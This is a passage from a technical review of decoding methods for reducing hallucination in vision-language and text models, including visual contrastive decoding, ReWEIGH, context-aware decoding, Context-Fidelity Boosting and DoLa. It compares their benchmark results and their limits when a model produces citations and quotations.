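The contrast pushed answers towards "yes" in both cases. This improved accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, but reduced it on the GQA questions, where the model had already answered "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues then tried two crude ways of getting more "yes" answers on the COCO questions. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible gave an accuracy of 87.6%. Choosing "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close gave 89.6%, which was better than visual contrastive decoding.

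The plausibility constraint explains much of the gain over sampling. In one case from Yin and colleagues, the model gave "no", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would get this wrong about once in eleven tries. The constraint removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no". The model then always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding, even without the contrastive step.

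On the GQA questions with popular absent objects, the constraint alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.6%, and the full method reached 78.7%. The difference was larger on the questions with random absent objects, where the constraint alone reached 85.4% and the full method reached 86.6%. Yin and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, though on these questions too the share of "yes" answers moved closer to half.

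Captions test the original claim better than yes/no questions do, because a method cannot improve its score by favouring "yes". In Yin and colleagues' experiment, visual contrastive decoding raised CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, the share of captions that mention absent objects, from 21.6% to 25.4% under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the share rose from 23.2% to 25.8% with visual contrastive decoding but fell to 22.4% with the constraint alone.

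Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the caption test to newer models. They also included self-introspective decoding, a variant whose second pass keeps only the parts of the picture to which the model pays least attention. The table gives CHAIR<sub>S</sub> for 500 COCO images, with $\beta$ at 0.1 wherever the constraint applies:

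| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint, no contrast | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on every model, and it needs only one pass. On the two newer models, the constraint worked better alone than with either kind of contrast. The case against self-introspective decoding is weaker on LLaVA-1.5, where it beat the constraint alone.

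### Whether the contrast picks out false answers

A method could perform worse than greedy decoding and still provide useful information about which objects are absent. Bendre and colleagues tested this on 9,000 POPE questions. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 3,453 questions about objects that were present and to 257 about objects that were not. For each of these answers, they calculated how much the contrast changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. If the contrast corrected errors, it would shift the false "yes" answers toward "no" more than the true ones.

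Visual contrastive decoding had an AUC of 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a stronger push away from "yes" than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes".

An insensitive test could also produce a figure near 0.5. To rule that out, Bendre and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to judge whether the object was in the picture. An artificial correction based on the probe scored 0.885 on the same test. This showed that the test could detect a useful correction and that the model contained the information needed for one. The noised pass also contained much of that information, so subtracting one pass from the other largely cancelled it.

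Two substitutes for the contrast support the same conclusion. Bendre and colleagues first added one fixed number to the "yes" side of every question. The best number gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for visual contrastive decoding. They chose and tested that number on the same 9,000 questions, which favours it slightly, but a single number fitted to that many questions can't overfit by much.

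For captions, they replaced the contrast with random noise that had the same average and spread, and kept the plausibility constraint. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> on LLaVA-1.5 was 51.4% with the noise and 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding. They describe drawing new noise at each step. If all tokens received the same draw, the softmax would cancel it and leave only the constraint. In either case, the noise contained no information about the picture and still did better than visual contrastive decoding. Noise matched to self-introspective decoding scored about the same as that method, at 51.5% and 51.8%.

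Chen and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict on some other forms of contrast. Their benchmark, CONCOR, avoids both the yes-or-no format and the plausibility constraint. It shows a model one of 2,000 COCO images and asks which of five objects is in it. In the main version one object is present and four are absent. They read the logits of all five options at the same point in the answer and check whether the contrast increases the true object's average lead over the absent ones. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

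| Method | What the second pass changes | Questions where the true object's lead grew | Accuracy at $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy at $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | noise in the picture | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | a misleading instruction in the prompt | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Self-introspective decoding | only the least relevant parts of the picture | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
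| AvisC | parts of the picture chosen by attention | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Visual contrastive decoding failed again, and increasing its strength made the results worse, as the two-token condition predicts when the contrast usually reduces the true object's lead. The other methods helped on this model. However, on the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, another open model, the instruction method increased the true object's lead in only 5.6% of questions and lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC improved accuracy on all four models in the study.

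These gains may come partly from sharper probabilities. If the second pass gave all five options the same logit, the formula at $\alpha = 1$ would double the gaps between the clean logits, which is the same as halving the temperature. The true object's lead would grow whenever the model already preferred it, and accuracy under sampling would rise even though the contrast had corrected nothing. CONCOR reports accuracy under sampling, so a greedy baseline would help show how much of the improvement comes from the contrast. The evidence against visual contrastive decoding is strong, since three teams found that it did not do what it was designed to do, but it is still unclear whether every form of contrast fails.

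### How ReWEIGH measures evidence in the picture

In *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) measure how much the model's internal state at each position in the image supports each word, and lower the logits of words with unusually little support. Their method, ReWEIGH, does not need a second pass through the model.

At every layer, the model holds a vector of activations for each picture position. Normally only the last layer's vector at the end of the text goes through the output head, which turns activations into logits. ReWEIGH also takes the vectors for the picture positions from a layer near the end of the network and passes them through that head. This gives each position a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a position that covers part of a pizza, "pizza" might score high and "fork" low.

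The scores need combining across positions, and averaging probabilities works badly. Some positions concentrate their probability on a few tokens and others spread it widely. In LLaVA-1.5, the probability of the tenth-ranked token was typically 13.8 times as high at a position near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) as at one near the bottom (the 10th). ReWEIGH therefore uses ranks. If $r_j(w)$ is the rank of token $w$ at position $j$, and there are $P$ positions, the evidence for the token is its mean reciprocal rank:

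$$e(w) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\frac{1}{r_j(w)}$$

If a token ranks 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th at four positions, its evidence is (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001)/4, or about 0.28. The position where it ranks first contributes most of the total, which suits an object that fills only part of the picture. The evidence doesn't change as the caption grows, so ReWEIGH calculates it once per image and stores it.

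### Each token's usual level, and the penalty

A given amount of evidence can be normal for one token and low for another. In LLaVA-1.5, differences between tokens accounted for 66.4% of the variation in evidence, and differences between images for the rest. ReWEIGH therefore compares the evidence for each token with that token's usual level.

To find that level, Jeong and colleagues had the unmodified model describe 500 images, which did not need labels. At each step they recorded the evidence for every plausible next token, meaning those in the smallest group that held 90% of the probability, with a minimum of 2 tokens and a maximum of 50. A token's reference, $b(w)$, is the median of its recorded values, and the common scale, $b_0$, is the median of the values for all tokens pooled.

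Some references rest on a few scattered observations. For these, ReWEIGH estimates a plausible range for the true median and calculates how much the penalty would change, on average, if the reference moved from one end of that range to the other. It does not adjust a token if that average change is at least half the maximum penalty, or if the token has fewer than six observations. In LLaVA-1.5, 2,580 tokens passed this check.

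While the model writes, ReWEIGH again takes the plausible next tokens and adjusts those with a reliable reference:

$$s(w) = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{b(w)-e(w)}{b_0}\right)\right) \qquad z'(w) = z(w) - \lambda\,s(w)$$

The number $s$ is 0 for a token with at least its usual evidence and rises to 1 for a token whose evidence falls short of the usual level by $b_0$ or more. ReWEIGH never raises a logit, and its maximum penalty $\lambda$ was 1.1 for LLaVA-1.5.

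Suppose a model is describing a pizza on a table and has two candidates for the next word. With $b_0$ = 0.004 and $\lambda$ = 1.1, the invented numbers work out like this:

| Token | Logit | Usual evidence | Evidence in this image | $s$ | Penalty | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 9.0 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 8.175 |
| plate | 8.6 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 |

The adjustment changes the greedy decoding output from "fork" to "plate". If "fork" had been ahead by more than 1.1, no penalty could have put "plate" in front. The cap means that ReWEIGH can cut a token's odds against an unpenalised rival by at most a factor of three.

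Jeong and colleagues recorded a real example of such a step. LLaVA-1.5 was about to write "cars" (logit 17.0) for an image that contained none. The evidence for "cars" was less than a tenth of its usual level, so the token received the full penalty and its logit fell to 15.9. "Traffic" had almost six times its usual evidence and kept its logit of 16.3. The caption then mentioned traffic lights, which were in the image.

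When Jeong and colleagues removed the cap, the share of captions with an absent object (CHAIR<sub>S</sub>) fell further, but the model started to repeat itself, in one case naming the same object 122 times. CHAIR<sub>I</sub> rose to 29.7%, compared with 15.6% for greedy decoding. Removing the rule for unreliable tokens made much less difference. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was 44.4% without the rule and 44.8% for the full method, so the rule had no measured benefit.

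### ReWEIGH compared with greedy decoding and other methods

The main test used 500 COCO images that had played no part in choosing the settings. Both ReWEIGH and the unmodified model decoded greedily. Each cell gives the greedy result first and then the result with ReWEIGH:

| Model | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6% → 44.8% | 15.6% → 12.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
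| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% → 25.4% | 9.6% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 58.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 49.6% → 46.0% | 14.0% → 12.5% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 34.0% → 32.6% | 8.7% → 7.8% | 64.8% → 63.7% |

Mentions of absent objects fell by 10% to 21%. The smallest change in CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, on LLaVA-NeXT, was seven captions out of 500 and could easily be chance. But both error rates fell on all eleven models that Jeong and colleagues tried, which had up to 32 billion parameters, and that is unlikely to be chance. Recall also fell on nine of the eleven, usually by about a point, so part of the improvement came with captions that left out more real objects.

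The gain on LLaVA-1.5 may be slightly overstated. Changing the maximum penalty from 1.1 to 1.0 gave a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 46.2% on the same images, and changing it to 1.2 gave 46.8%. Both are still clear improvements on 52.6%.

ReWEIGH added 1.33% to the time per token once it had stored the evidence for an image, or 2.40% including the time to calculate that evidence. Visual contrastive decoding took about twice as long as greedy decoding.

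Several other methods had lower error rates than ReWEIGH on particular models. On Qwen2.5-VL, OPERA, which uses attention patterns to steer a search through several continuations at once, reduced CHAIR<sub>S</sub> to 20.2%. ReVisiT, which uses one picture position at each step, had the lowest CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, 6.8%. But both named fewer of the objects in the picture, with recall of 48.5% for OPERA and 52.3% for ReVisiT, compared with 58.7% for ReWEIGH. OPERA also took eight times as long as greedy decoding. On LLaVA-1.5, PAI, which strengthens the model's attention to the picture, reduced CHAIR<sub>S</sub> to 42.4%, but its recall was only 67.1%.

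OPERA also scored higher than ReWEIGH with three of the four models on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images. With Qwen2.5-VL, OPERA scored 71.0 points and ReWEIGH 59.5. ReWEIGH hardly changed the answers to yes-or-no questions, probably because it works on words that name things in the picture. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes such questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 72.0% with or without ReWEIGH, while OPERA raised it to 74.9%.

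### Which criticisms apply to ReWEIGH

The most damaging finding about visual contrastive decoding is that greedy decoding does better. This doesn't apply to ReWEIGH, because its baseline was already greedy, so a switch away from sampling can't explain the gain. The criticism of the plausibility constraint doesn't apply either, because ReWEIGH removes no candidates. The criticism about bias towards "yes" doesn't apply to ReWEIGH's main results, which come from captions.

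The comparison between the two methods is less fair because Jeong and colleagues ran each competing method with its original settings, so visual contrastive decoding used sampling while ReWEIGH did not. Visual contrastive decoding's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 59.0% on LLaVA-1.5, compared with ReWEIGH's 44.8%, reflects both the contrastive adjustment and the sampling.

The noise control raises a harder question, which is whether the adjustment needs information about the picture at all. Jeong and colleagues did not try random noise, but they ran similar controls on LLaVA-1.5:

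| Evidence or reference used | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no adjustment | 52.6% |
| ReWEIGH | 44.8% |
| Evidence from a different image | 50.2% |
| Evidence set to zero for every token | 49.8% |
| References shuffled between tokens | 56.0% |
| One reference for all tokens | 58.4% |

With the evidence set to zero, the penalty depends only on the token, not the picture. That version still achieved 2.8 of the 7.8 points of improvement. The criticism therefore applies in part, because roughly a third of the gain seems to come from discouraging certain words in general. The other two thirds required evidence from the right image, and no one has shown that much for visual contrastive decoding. Shuffling the references made captions worse than no adjustment, so the penalty also has to fall on the right tokens.

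Nobody has run Bendre and colleagues' selectivity test on ReWEIGH. The closest available result measures how well its rank-based evidence separates absent objects from real ones among the objects the model named. The AUC was 0.679 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.619 on Qwen2.5-VL, which is clearly better than chance but would make a poor detector. Averaged probabilities, which Jeong and colleagues rejected, scored slightly higher, at 0.718 and 0.634. However, they led to worse captions, with a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of 50.0% at the same average adjustment size.

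CHAIR checks for only 80 kinds of object, so every caption result, including ReWEIGH's, leaves out invented objects that aren't on that list. AMBER, which has its own vocabulary, gave similar results. The share of descriptions mentioning an object absent from the image fell on all four models, from 19.0% to 16.4% on LLaVA-1.5.

ReWEIGH needs the model's internal activations, which companies don't usually expose to people who use their models over the internet, and Jeong and colleagues calibrated and tuned it separately for each model. It can only discourage words that lack support, so it can't supply a fact that neither the picture nor the model contains. This is a more serious limitation for references than for captions.

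## The same adjustments in text: context-aware decoding and Context-Fidelity Boosting

A model answering from a document can follow expectations from its training instead of the evidence in the prompt, just as a model shown a picture of a black banana can call it yellow. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of Meta's LLaMA model a passage stating that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

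In their survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) group visual contrastive decoding with two text methods, context-aware decoding and DoLa. All three compare two sets of logits and favour tokens that score higher in the first set than in the second, but they differ in where the second set comes from.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues' method runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and the question and once with the question alone. Both passes include the answer so far. It then combines the logits from the two passes with the formula from visual contrastive decoding, $(1+\alpha)\,z_d - \alpha\,z_0$, where $z_d$ is a token's logit with the document and $z_0$ is its logit without.

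The formula divides each token's probability with the document by its probability without it, raises that ratio to the power $\alpha$, and multiplies the token's probability by the result. If the document doesn't change any token's probability, every ratio is 1 and the output stays the same. But even irrelevant passages nearly always shift the probabilities a little, and the formula amplifies those shifts too.

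Deleting a document removes all of its evidence from the prompt, whereas adding noise to a picture leaves parts of it visible. But deletion can leave a strange prompt, such as the instruction in the summarisation tests to summarise an article that wasn't there. The two passes also become less distinct as the answer grows, because the second pass can pick up information from words the model has already copied from the document.

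The main test was NQ-Swap, which pairs each question with a passage where the answer has been replaced by another name, date or number of the same type. A model scores a point for giving the replacement. The table also shows results for the original passages.

| Model | Altered passages, ordinary | Altered passages, context-aware | Original passages, ordinary | Original passages, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
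| LLaMA 30B | 9.6% | 37.7% | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1% | 36.8% | 22.8% | 32.1% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0% | 77.1% | 85.5% | 82.5% |

Both conditions used greedy decoding and neither had a plausibility constraint, so these gains can't come from the two things that explained most of visual contrastive decoding's gains. But the gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, the only one of these models trained to follow instructions. It did slightly worse on the original passages. Shi and colleagues attribute that to its training on the same questions, but newer models show a similar loss.

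The method also improved summaries. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it raised LLaMA 30B's score from 76.8 to 87.8 on FactKB, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its article. In one example from another news collection, the summary from ordinary decoding included an age for a dead actor, although the article didn't mention one. The summary from context-aware decoding left the age out.

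### Faithfulness and truth

A high score on NQ-Swap means a model repeats false statements when the passage contains them. This is faithfulness, or agreement with the supplied text, and it can conflict with truth. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful but wrong if the question is who holds the office now, though it is right if the question is who held it according to the document.

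Context-aware decoding doesn't distinguish correct context from incorrect context. If a passage contains a wrong date, removing the passage may lower that date's probability more than any other token's, so the method promotes the date. It would do the same with a wrong year in a bibliography when a model copies the reference.

A quotation should be faithful to its source, even if that means repeating a wrong date. The method does not account for whether the source is true, but this is less of a problem for quotations than for most other uses.

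### Answers that were already right

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Accept or Repair*, 2026) compared several of these methods on six newer instruction-trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the table, "altered" passages support a false answer and "ordinary" passages support the true one. The first two columns give the change in average score relative to sampling from the same prompt. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on ordinary passages that became wrong when the method was applied.

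| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 | 12.2% |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 3.9% |
| No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.9% |
| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 0.0% |

AdaCAD is a version of context-aware decoding that contrasts the two passes more strongly when they disagree more. The contrast caused errors when the passage already supported the answer, in one case changing the correct answer "111" to "two".

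Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, address a related harm, in which an uninformative passage makes the model wrongly answer a question it would have got right from memory. In one example, Llama 3.1 was asked when the United States normalised relations with China. Without a passage, it gave the right date, 1 January 1979. With a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978, it answered "1978" under both ordinary and context-aware decoding.

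Their method also makes two passes, but it usually chooses between them instead of subtracting one from the other. It measures the disagreement between the passes with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. At each token it applies three rules in order:

1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the top token without the document leads the runner-up by at least 30 percentage points, use the logits from the pass without the document.
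2. Otherwise, if the top token with the document leads by at least 5 points, use the logits from that pass.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method.

The third rule applied to only 1–2% of tokens. Under greedy decoding, the first rule always selects the token that the model would have chosen without the document. This guarantee covers a whole answer only if the first rule applies at every step, and it preserves wrong answers as well as right ones.

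In Tao and Agrawal's main test on Llama-3.1-8B, the method answered 66.0% of questions with misleading passages correctly, compared with 36.2% for ordinary decoding with the passage and 11.4% for context-aware decoding. These scores counted only answers that exactly matched the reference answer. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers by meaning, on a larger set of the same questions, the method scored 52.2% and ordinary decoding 51.3%. Under that judge, the method's largest lead over ordinary decoding on any of the ten question sets was 4.8 points. In a separate check on 100 questions with misleading passages, the method got 31% right and ordinary decoding 29%, while the model without any passage got 50%. Much of the exact-match gain may therefore come from how the answers were worded.

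The method does little harm in Lee and colleagues' test too, but it corrected only 1.2% of the wrong answers to altered passages, compared with 22.0% for context-aware decoding. This small effect is unsurprising because the method mostly uses ordinary logits. However, Lee and colleagues sampled their answers, and the method's guarantee does not cover sampling.

Their own method, Accept-or-Repair, first produces an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words occur in the passage, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding. It made 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. It checks a finished answer against the text, while the other methods adjust one token at a time. The check suits short answers that can be copied from the passage, but it would still accept words copied from the wrong place.

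Context-aware decoding needs two passes for every token, so *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) says it takes twice as much computation as ordinary decoding. Lee and colleagues instead count the tokens processed, including the prompt, and find an increase of only 18%, because the second prompt leaves out the passage. Accept-or-Repair processed 71% more tokens than ordinary decoding.

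### Three ways to boost words from the source

Contrastive methods infer the document's influence by removing it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, instead raise the logits of every token that appears in the document. They took the idea from watermarking, which adds a small bonus to a chosen set of tokens so that software can later recognise machine-written text.

The first version, static boosting, adds the same bonus $\delta$ to each of these tokens. This multiplies their odds relative to any token outside the source by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 for a bonus of 2.

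The second version, context-aware boosting, sets the bonus according to how much the source changes the model's prediction:

$$\delta(D) = \delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})\,D$$

$D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published procedure calculates it once, before the answer begins. If the minimum bonus is 1, the maximum is 3 and $D$ is 0.5, the bonus would be 2 throughout the answer.

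The third version, token-aware boosting, divides the bonus unevenly. At each step it gives every source token $w$ a relevance score:

$$r(w) = 0.6\,a(w) + 0.4\,s(w)$$

The first term, $a(w)$, is the model's current attention to all occurrences of the token in the source. The second, $s(w)$, is the average similarity between the token's embedding (the vector that represents it in the model) and the embeddings of the source's tokens. The method divides each score by the average score and multiplies by $\delta(D)$ to get the token's bonus. For example, a token with 1.5 times the average score gets a bonus of $1.5\,\delta(D)$.

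ReWEIGH works in the other direction, lowering the logits of tokens that lack support. For static boosting, the direction makes no difference because the softmax depends only on gaps between logits. Adding 2 to the logit of every source token has the same effect as subtracting 2 from the logit of every other token. The methods differ in which tokens they treat as unsupported. ReWEIGH penalises only tokens with less evidence than usual, while static boosting puts every word outside the source at a disadvantage, including those in accurate paraphrases.

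These results are for Llama3-8B. CNN/DM and XSum are collections of news articles to summarise, and FactKB scores the summaries. The last two columns give question-answering accuracy.

| Method | CNN/DM | XSum | NQ-Synth | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 94.6 | 45.8 | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Static boosting | 95.2 | 66.3 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
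| Context-aware boosting | 97.2 | 66.9 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Token-aware boosting | 94.3 | 55.3 | 73.4% | 32.4% |

Boosting did well on summaries and on NQ-Synth, where the passages agree with the model's memory, according to Zhang and colleagues. It did badly on NQ-Swap, where the passages contradict the model's memory. Boosting had the same weakness on the other two models. On Llama2-13B, token-aware boosting answered 11.1% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for AdaCAD.

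The formulas suggest why. Context-aware decoding subtracts part of the logit that a remembered answer has without the document, so it pushes harder against answers the model remembers more strongly. Static boosting adds the same amount however confident the model is, so a strong enough memory outweighs it. Scaling the bonus by divergence was meant to help, but it hardly changed the results on the question sets.

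The tables compare boosting with contrastive methods but omit ordinary decoding, so they don't show whether boosting improves on it. This is a serious gap because greedy decoding often beat the contrastive methods for images. The baselines also rank differently across studies. AdaCAD scored far above context-aware decoding on NQ-Swap here, but well below it on altered passages in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

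Three human raters gave token-aware boosting an average of 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for context-aware decoding. Half of the 200 examples they rated came from NQ-Swap, which makes the ratings hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures.

The added complexity of the third version, token-aware boosting, also seems to bring little benefit. Removing attention from its relevance score barely changed the quality of summaries, while removing similarity ruined them. One possible reason for the damage is the division by the average. If attention were the only term, a token that received half of all the attention in a source with 200 distinct tokens would get 100 times the average bonus. Token-aware boosting was also slower, taking 10.4 seconds per CNN/DM summary compared with 1.4 for static boosting.

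### Boosting applied to a quoted sentence

Suppose the supplied document contains this sentence: "Of the 40 bridges inspected in May, 12 needed urgent repairs and 3 were closed." The model is quoting it and has reached the comma after "May". The table uses invented logits, treats each word or number as one token, and sets the bonus to 2 and $\alpha$ to 1. For token-aware boosting, "12" has 1.5 times the average relevance and "3" has half the average.

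| Next word | Logit with document | Logit without | Static boosting | Token-aware boosting | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| several | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Greedy decoding would write "several", which isn't in the source. Static boosting prevents that but writes "3", because both numbers receive the same bonus and "3" started with a slightly higher score. Context-aware boosting changes only the size of that shared bonus, so it makes the same mistake at any setting that lifts the numbers above "several". Token-aware boosting gets the number right here, but only because the model was attending to the right place. Context-aware decoding also gets it right, because the document raised the score of "12" more than that of "3".

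Static boosting also doesn't prevent omissions. After "12 needed", the next word should be "urgent", but if "repairs" has a slightly higher logit, it stays higher because both words are in the source and get the same boost. The result, "12 needed repairs", is a fabricated quotation made entirely of words from the source. Boosting raises the logits of source tokens without accounting for their order or for missing words. The set of boosted tokens also becomes less informative as the document gets longer, since a full report will contain most common words and all ten digits.

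No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding can fail differently, by restoring a familiar misquotation. Hamlet's line is "I knew him, Horatio", but people often remember it as "I knew him well". After "him", a model might give "well" a probability of 90% and the comma 10% without the text, but 40% and 60% with it. The divergence would be about 0.21, below the limit of 0.3, and "well" would lead by 80 points in the pass without the text. The first rule would then apply and the model would write "well", although greedy decoding with the text would have copied the line correctly.

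No one appears to have published a direct test of these methods on references or quotations. The available results come from summaries and from answers that are mostly short, where a paraphrase is often acceptable and a single correct name or number can earn full marks.

### DoLa: contrasting layers instead of documents

DoLa needs no document. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the output head to earlier layers as well as the last, a technique that ReWEIGH also uses. The result shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. At each token, the method picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, again measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It then scores each plausible token by how much its probability has grown:

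$$\text{score}(w) = \log \frac{p_{\text{final}}(w)}{p_{\text{early}}(w)}$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 50% in both the early and the final layer, while "Olympia" rises from 5% to 40%. Dividing each word's final probability by its early one gives 1 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia", so after the contrast "Olympia" has 89% of the probability shared by the two. The idea is that early layers supply words that fit the sentence and later layers add facts. In LLaMA 7B, predictions kept changing until the late layers for names and dates, but settled earlier for words such as "was" and "the".

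DoLa added only 1% to 8% to the time per token. Choosing the earlier layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding, so the choice of layer mattered. But a rise in a token's probability in the later layers doesn't show that the token is true. Huang points out that the rise can also come from an instruction taking effect or from the model becoming more confident in a mistake. If later layers raise the probability of the wrong author's name, DoLa raises it further. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct misinformation learned in training.

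DoLa can also make a model less willing to abstain. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it cut LLaMA 33B's "I have no comment" answers from 38.1% to 8.2%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model originally declined to comment. With DoLa, it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the test marked as false. Truthfulness rose for the other three model sizes, but a model that stops abstaining when it knows no source will produce more fabricated citations.

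## What limits these adjustments when the output is a citation

Adjustments that compare tokens with a picture or a passage can't be used when someone asks an assistant for a reference without supplying a document. Supplying documents solves that problem but leaves others, because every part of a reference has to be correct and a quotation has to match its source word for word. Most of the limits below are derived from the formulas, because there are no direct tests to draw on. The measurements come from captions, or from citations and quotations that models wrote with ordinary decoding.

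### Without a document, the contrast disappears

In the closed-book setting, context-aware decoding has no document to leave out of its second pass, so both passes have the same prompt and give each token the same logit $z$. The formula then returns that logit, whatever the strength $\alpha$:

$$(1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z = z$$

Two candidate surnames with logits of 3.0 and 2.6 keep those logits. Context-Fidelity Boosting also does nothing, because no token belongs to a source, and ReWEIGH has no picture positions to average over. All of this follows from the formulas.

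Some contrasts still run without a document. DoLa compares layers, and Huang lists others that disperse the model's attention in the second pass or otherwise induce it to hallucinate. These contrasts can bring out knowledge the model has but can't supply knowledge it lacks. Suppose a paper's true author is Okafor, a name the model never learned to connect with it. Okafor has a probability of 0.1% in both passes, while Smith has 20% in the normal pass and 10% in the weakened one. At $\alpha = 1$, the contrast raises Smith's lead over Okafor from 200:1 to 400:1 because the weakened pass was worse at producing a typical surname.

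### Topic words support invented titles too

The user's request is also text, so boosting could treat it as the source, but the words of a request support an invented title at least as well as a real one. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references from papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. One of them was "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", by John Smith and Jane Doe. A request for work on deep learning for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments would contain every word of that title except "techniques".

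A real title may share few words with the request it answers. A request for benchmarks of multistep reasoning in language models contains only three of the ten words in the title of a real paper, "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning", and one of the three is "of". Boosting the request's words would put "MuSR", "limits" and "soft" at a disadvantage and favour a title that paraphrases the request. How often this would happen is unknown, but invented titles tend to suit their subject. Ansari judged that 50 of the 66 wholly invented references had a plausible title for the field.

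Topic overlap is also a poor guide to whether a real source supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how often models noticed when the cited page of a court opinion was replaced with another page from the same case. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the swaps. With a prompt that directed it to the page, it caught 68.8%, but its false alarms rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. The paper attributes many of the misses to models accepting a related topic as support. These models could use what they had learned about language and law, whereas boosting uses little more than word overlap.

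### Rare names and common digits

ReWEIGH needs at least six observations to estimate a token's usual evidence, because it requires a 95% confidence interval for the median. If observations are independent, the true median lies between the smallest and largest of $n$ values with probability $1 - 2(1/2)^n$, which is 93.8% for five values and 96.9% for six.

Captions meet this requirement easily because they reuse a small set of words. When Jeong and colleagues calibrated ReWEIGH on ten images, it achieved half of its usual reduction in captions that mention absent objects, and 100 images were enough for the full reduction. References vary far more. Suppose 500 calibration answers each contain three references, with three authors per reference, for a total of 4,500 surnames. A surname shared by one author in 10,000 would appear 0.45 times on average. Reaching an average of six would take about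 6,700 answers, and many surnames are rarer.

Models often split rare names into pieces, some of which are common enough to calibrate. But the calibration data for a piece such as "ska" usually covers all the words that contain it, so it can't show whether a particular Polish surname belongs in a reference. Digits have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) lists an invented reference whose preprint identifier ended in 12345. A calibration set would contain thousands of examples of each digit, but none would show that this sequence was wrong.

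### A reference has to be right as a whole

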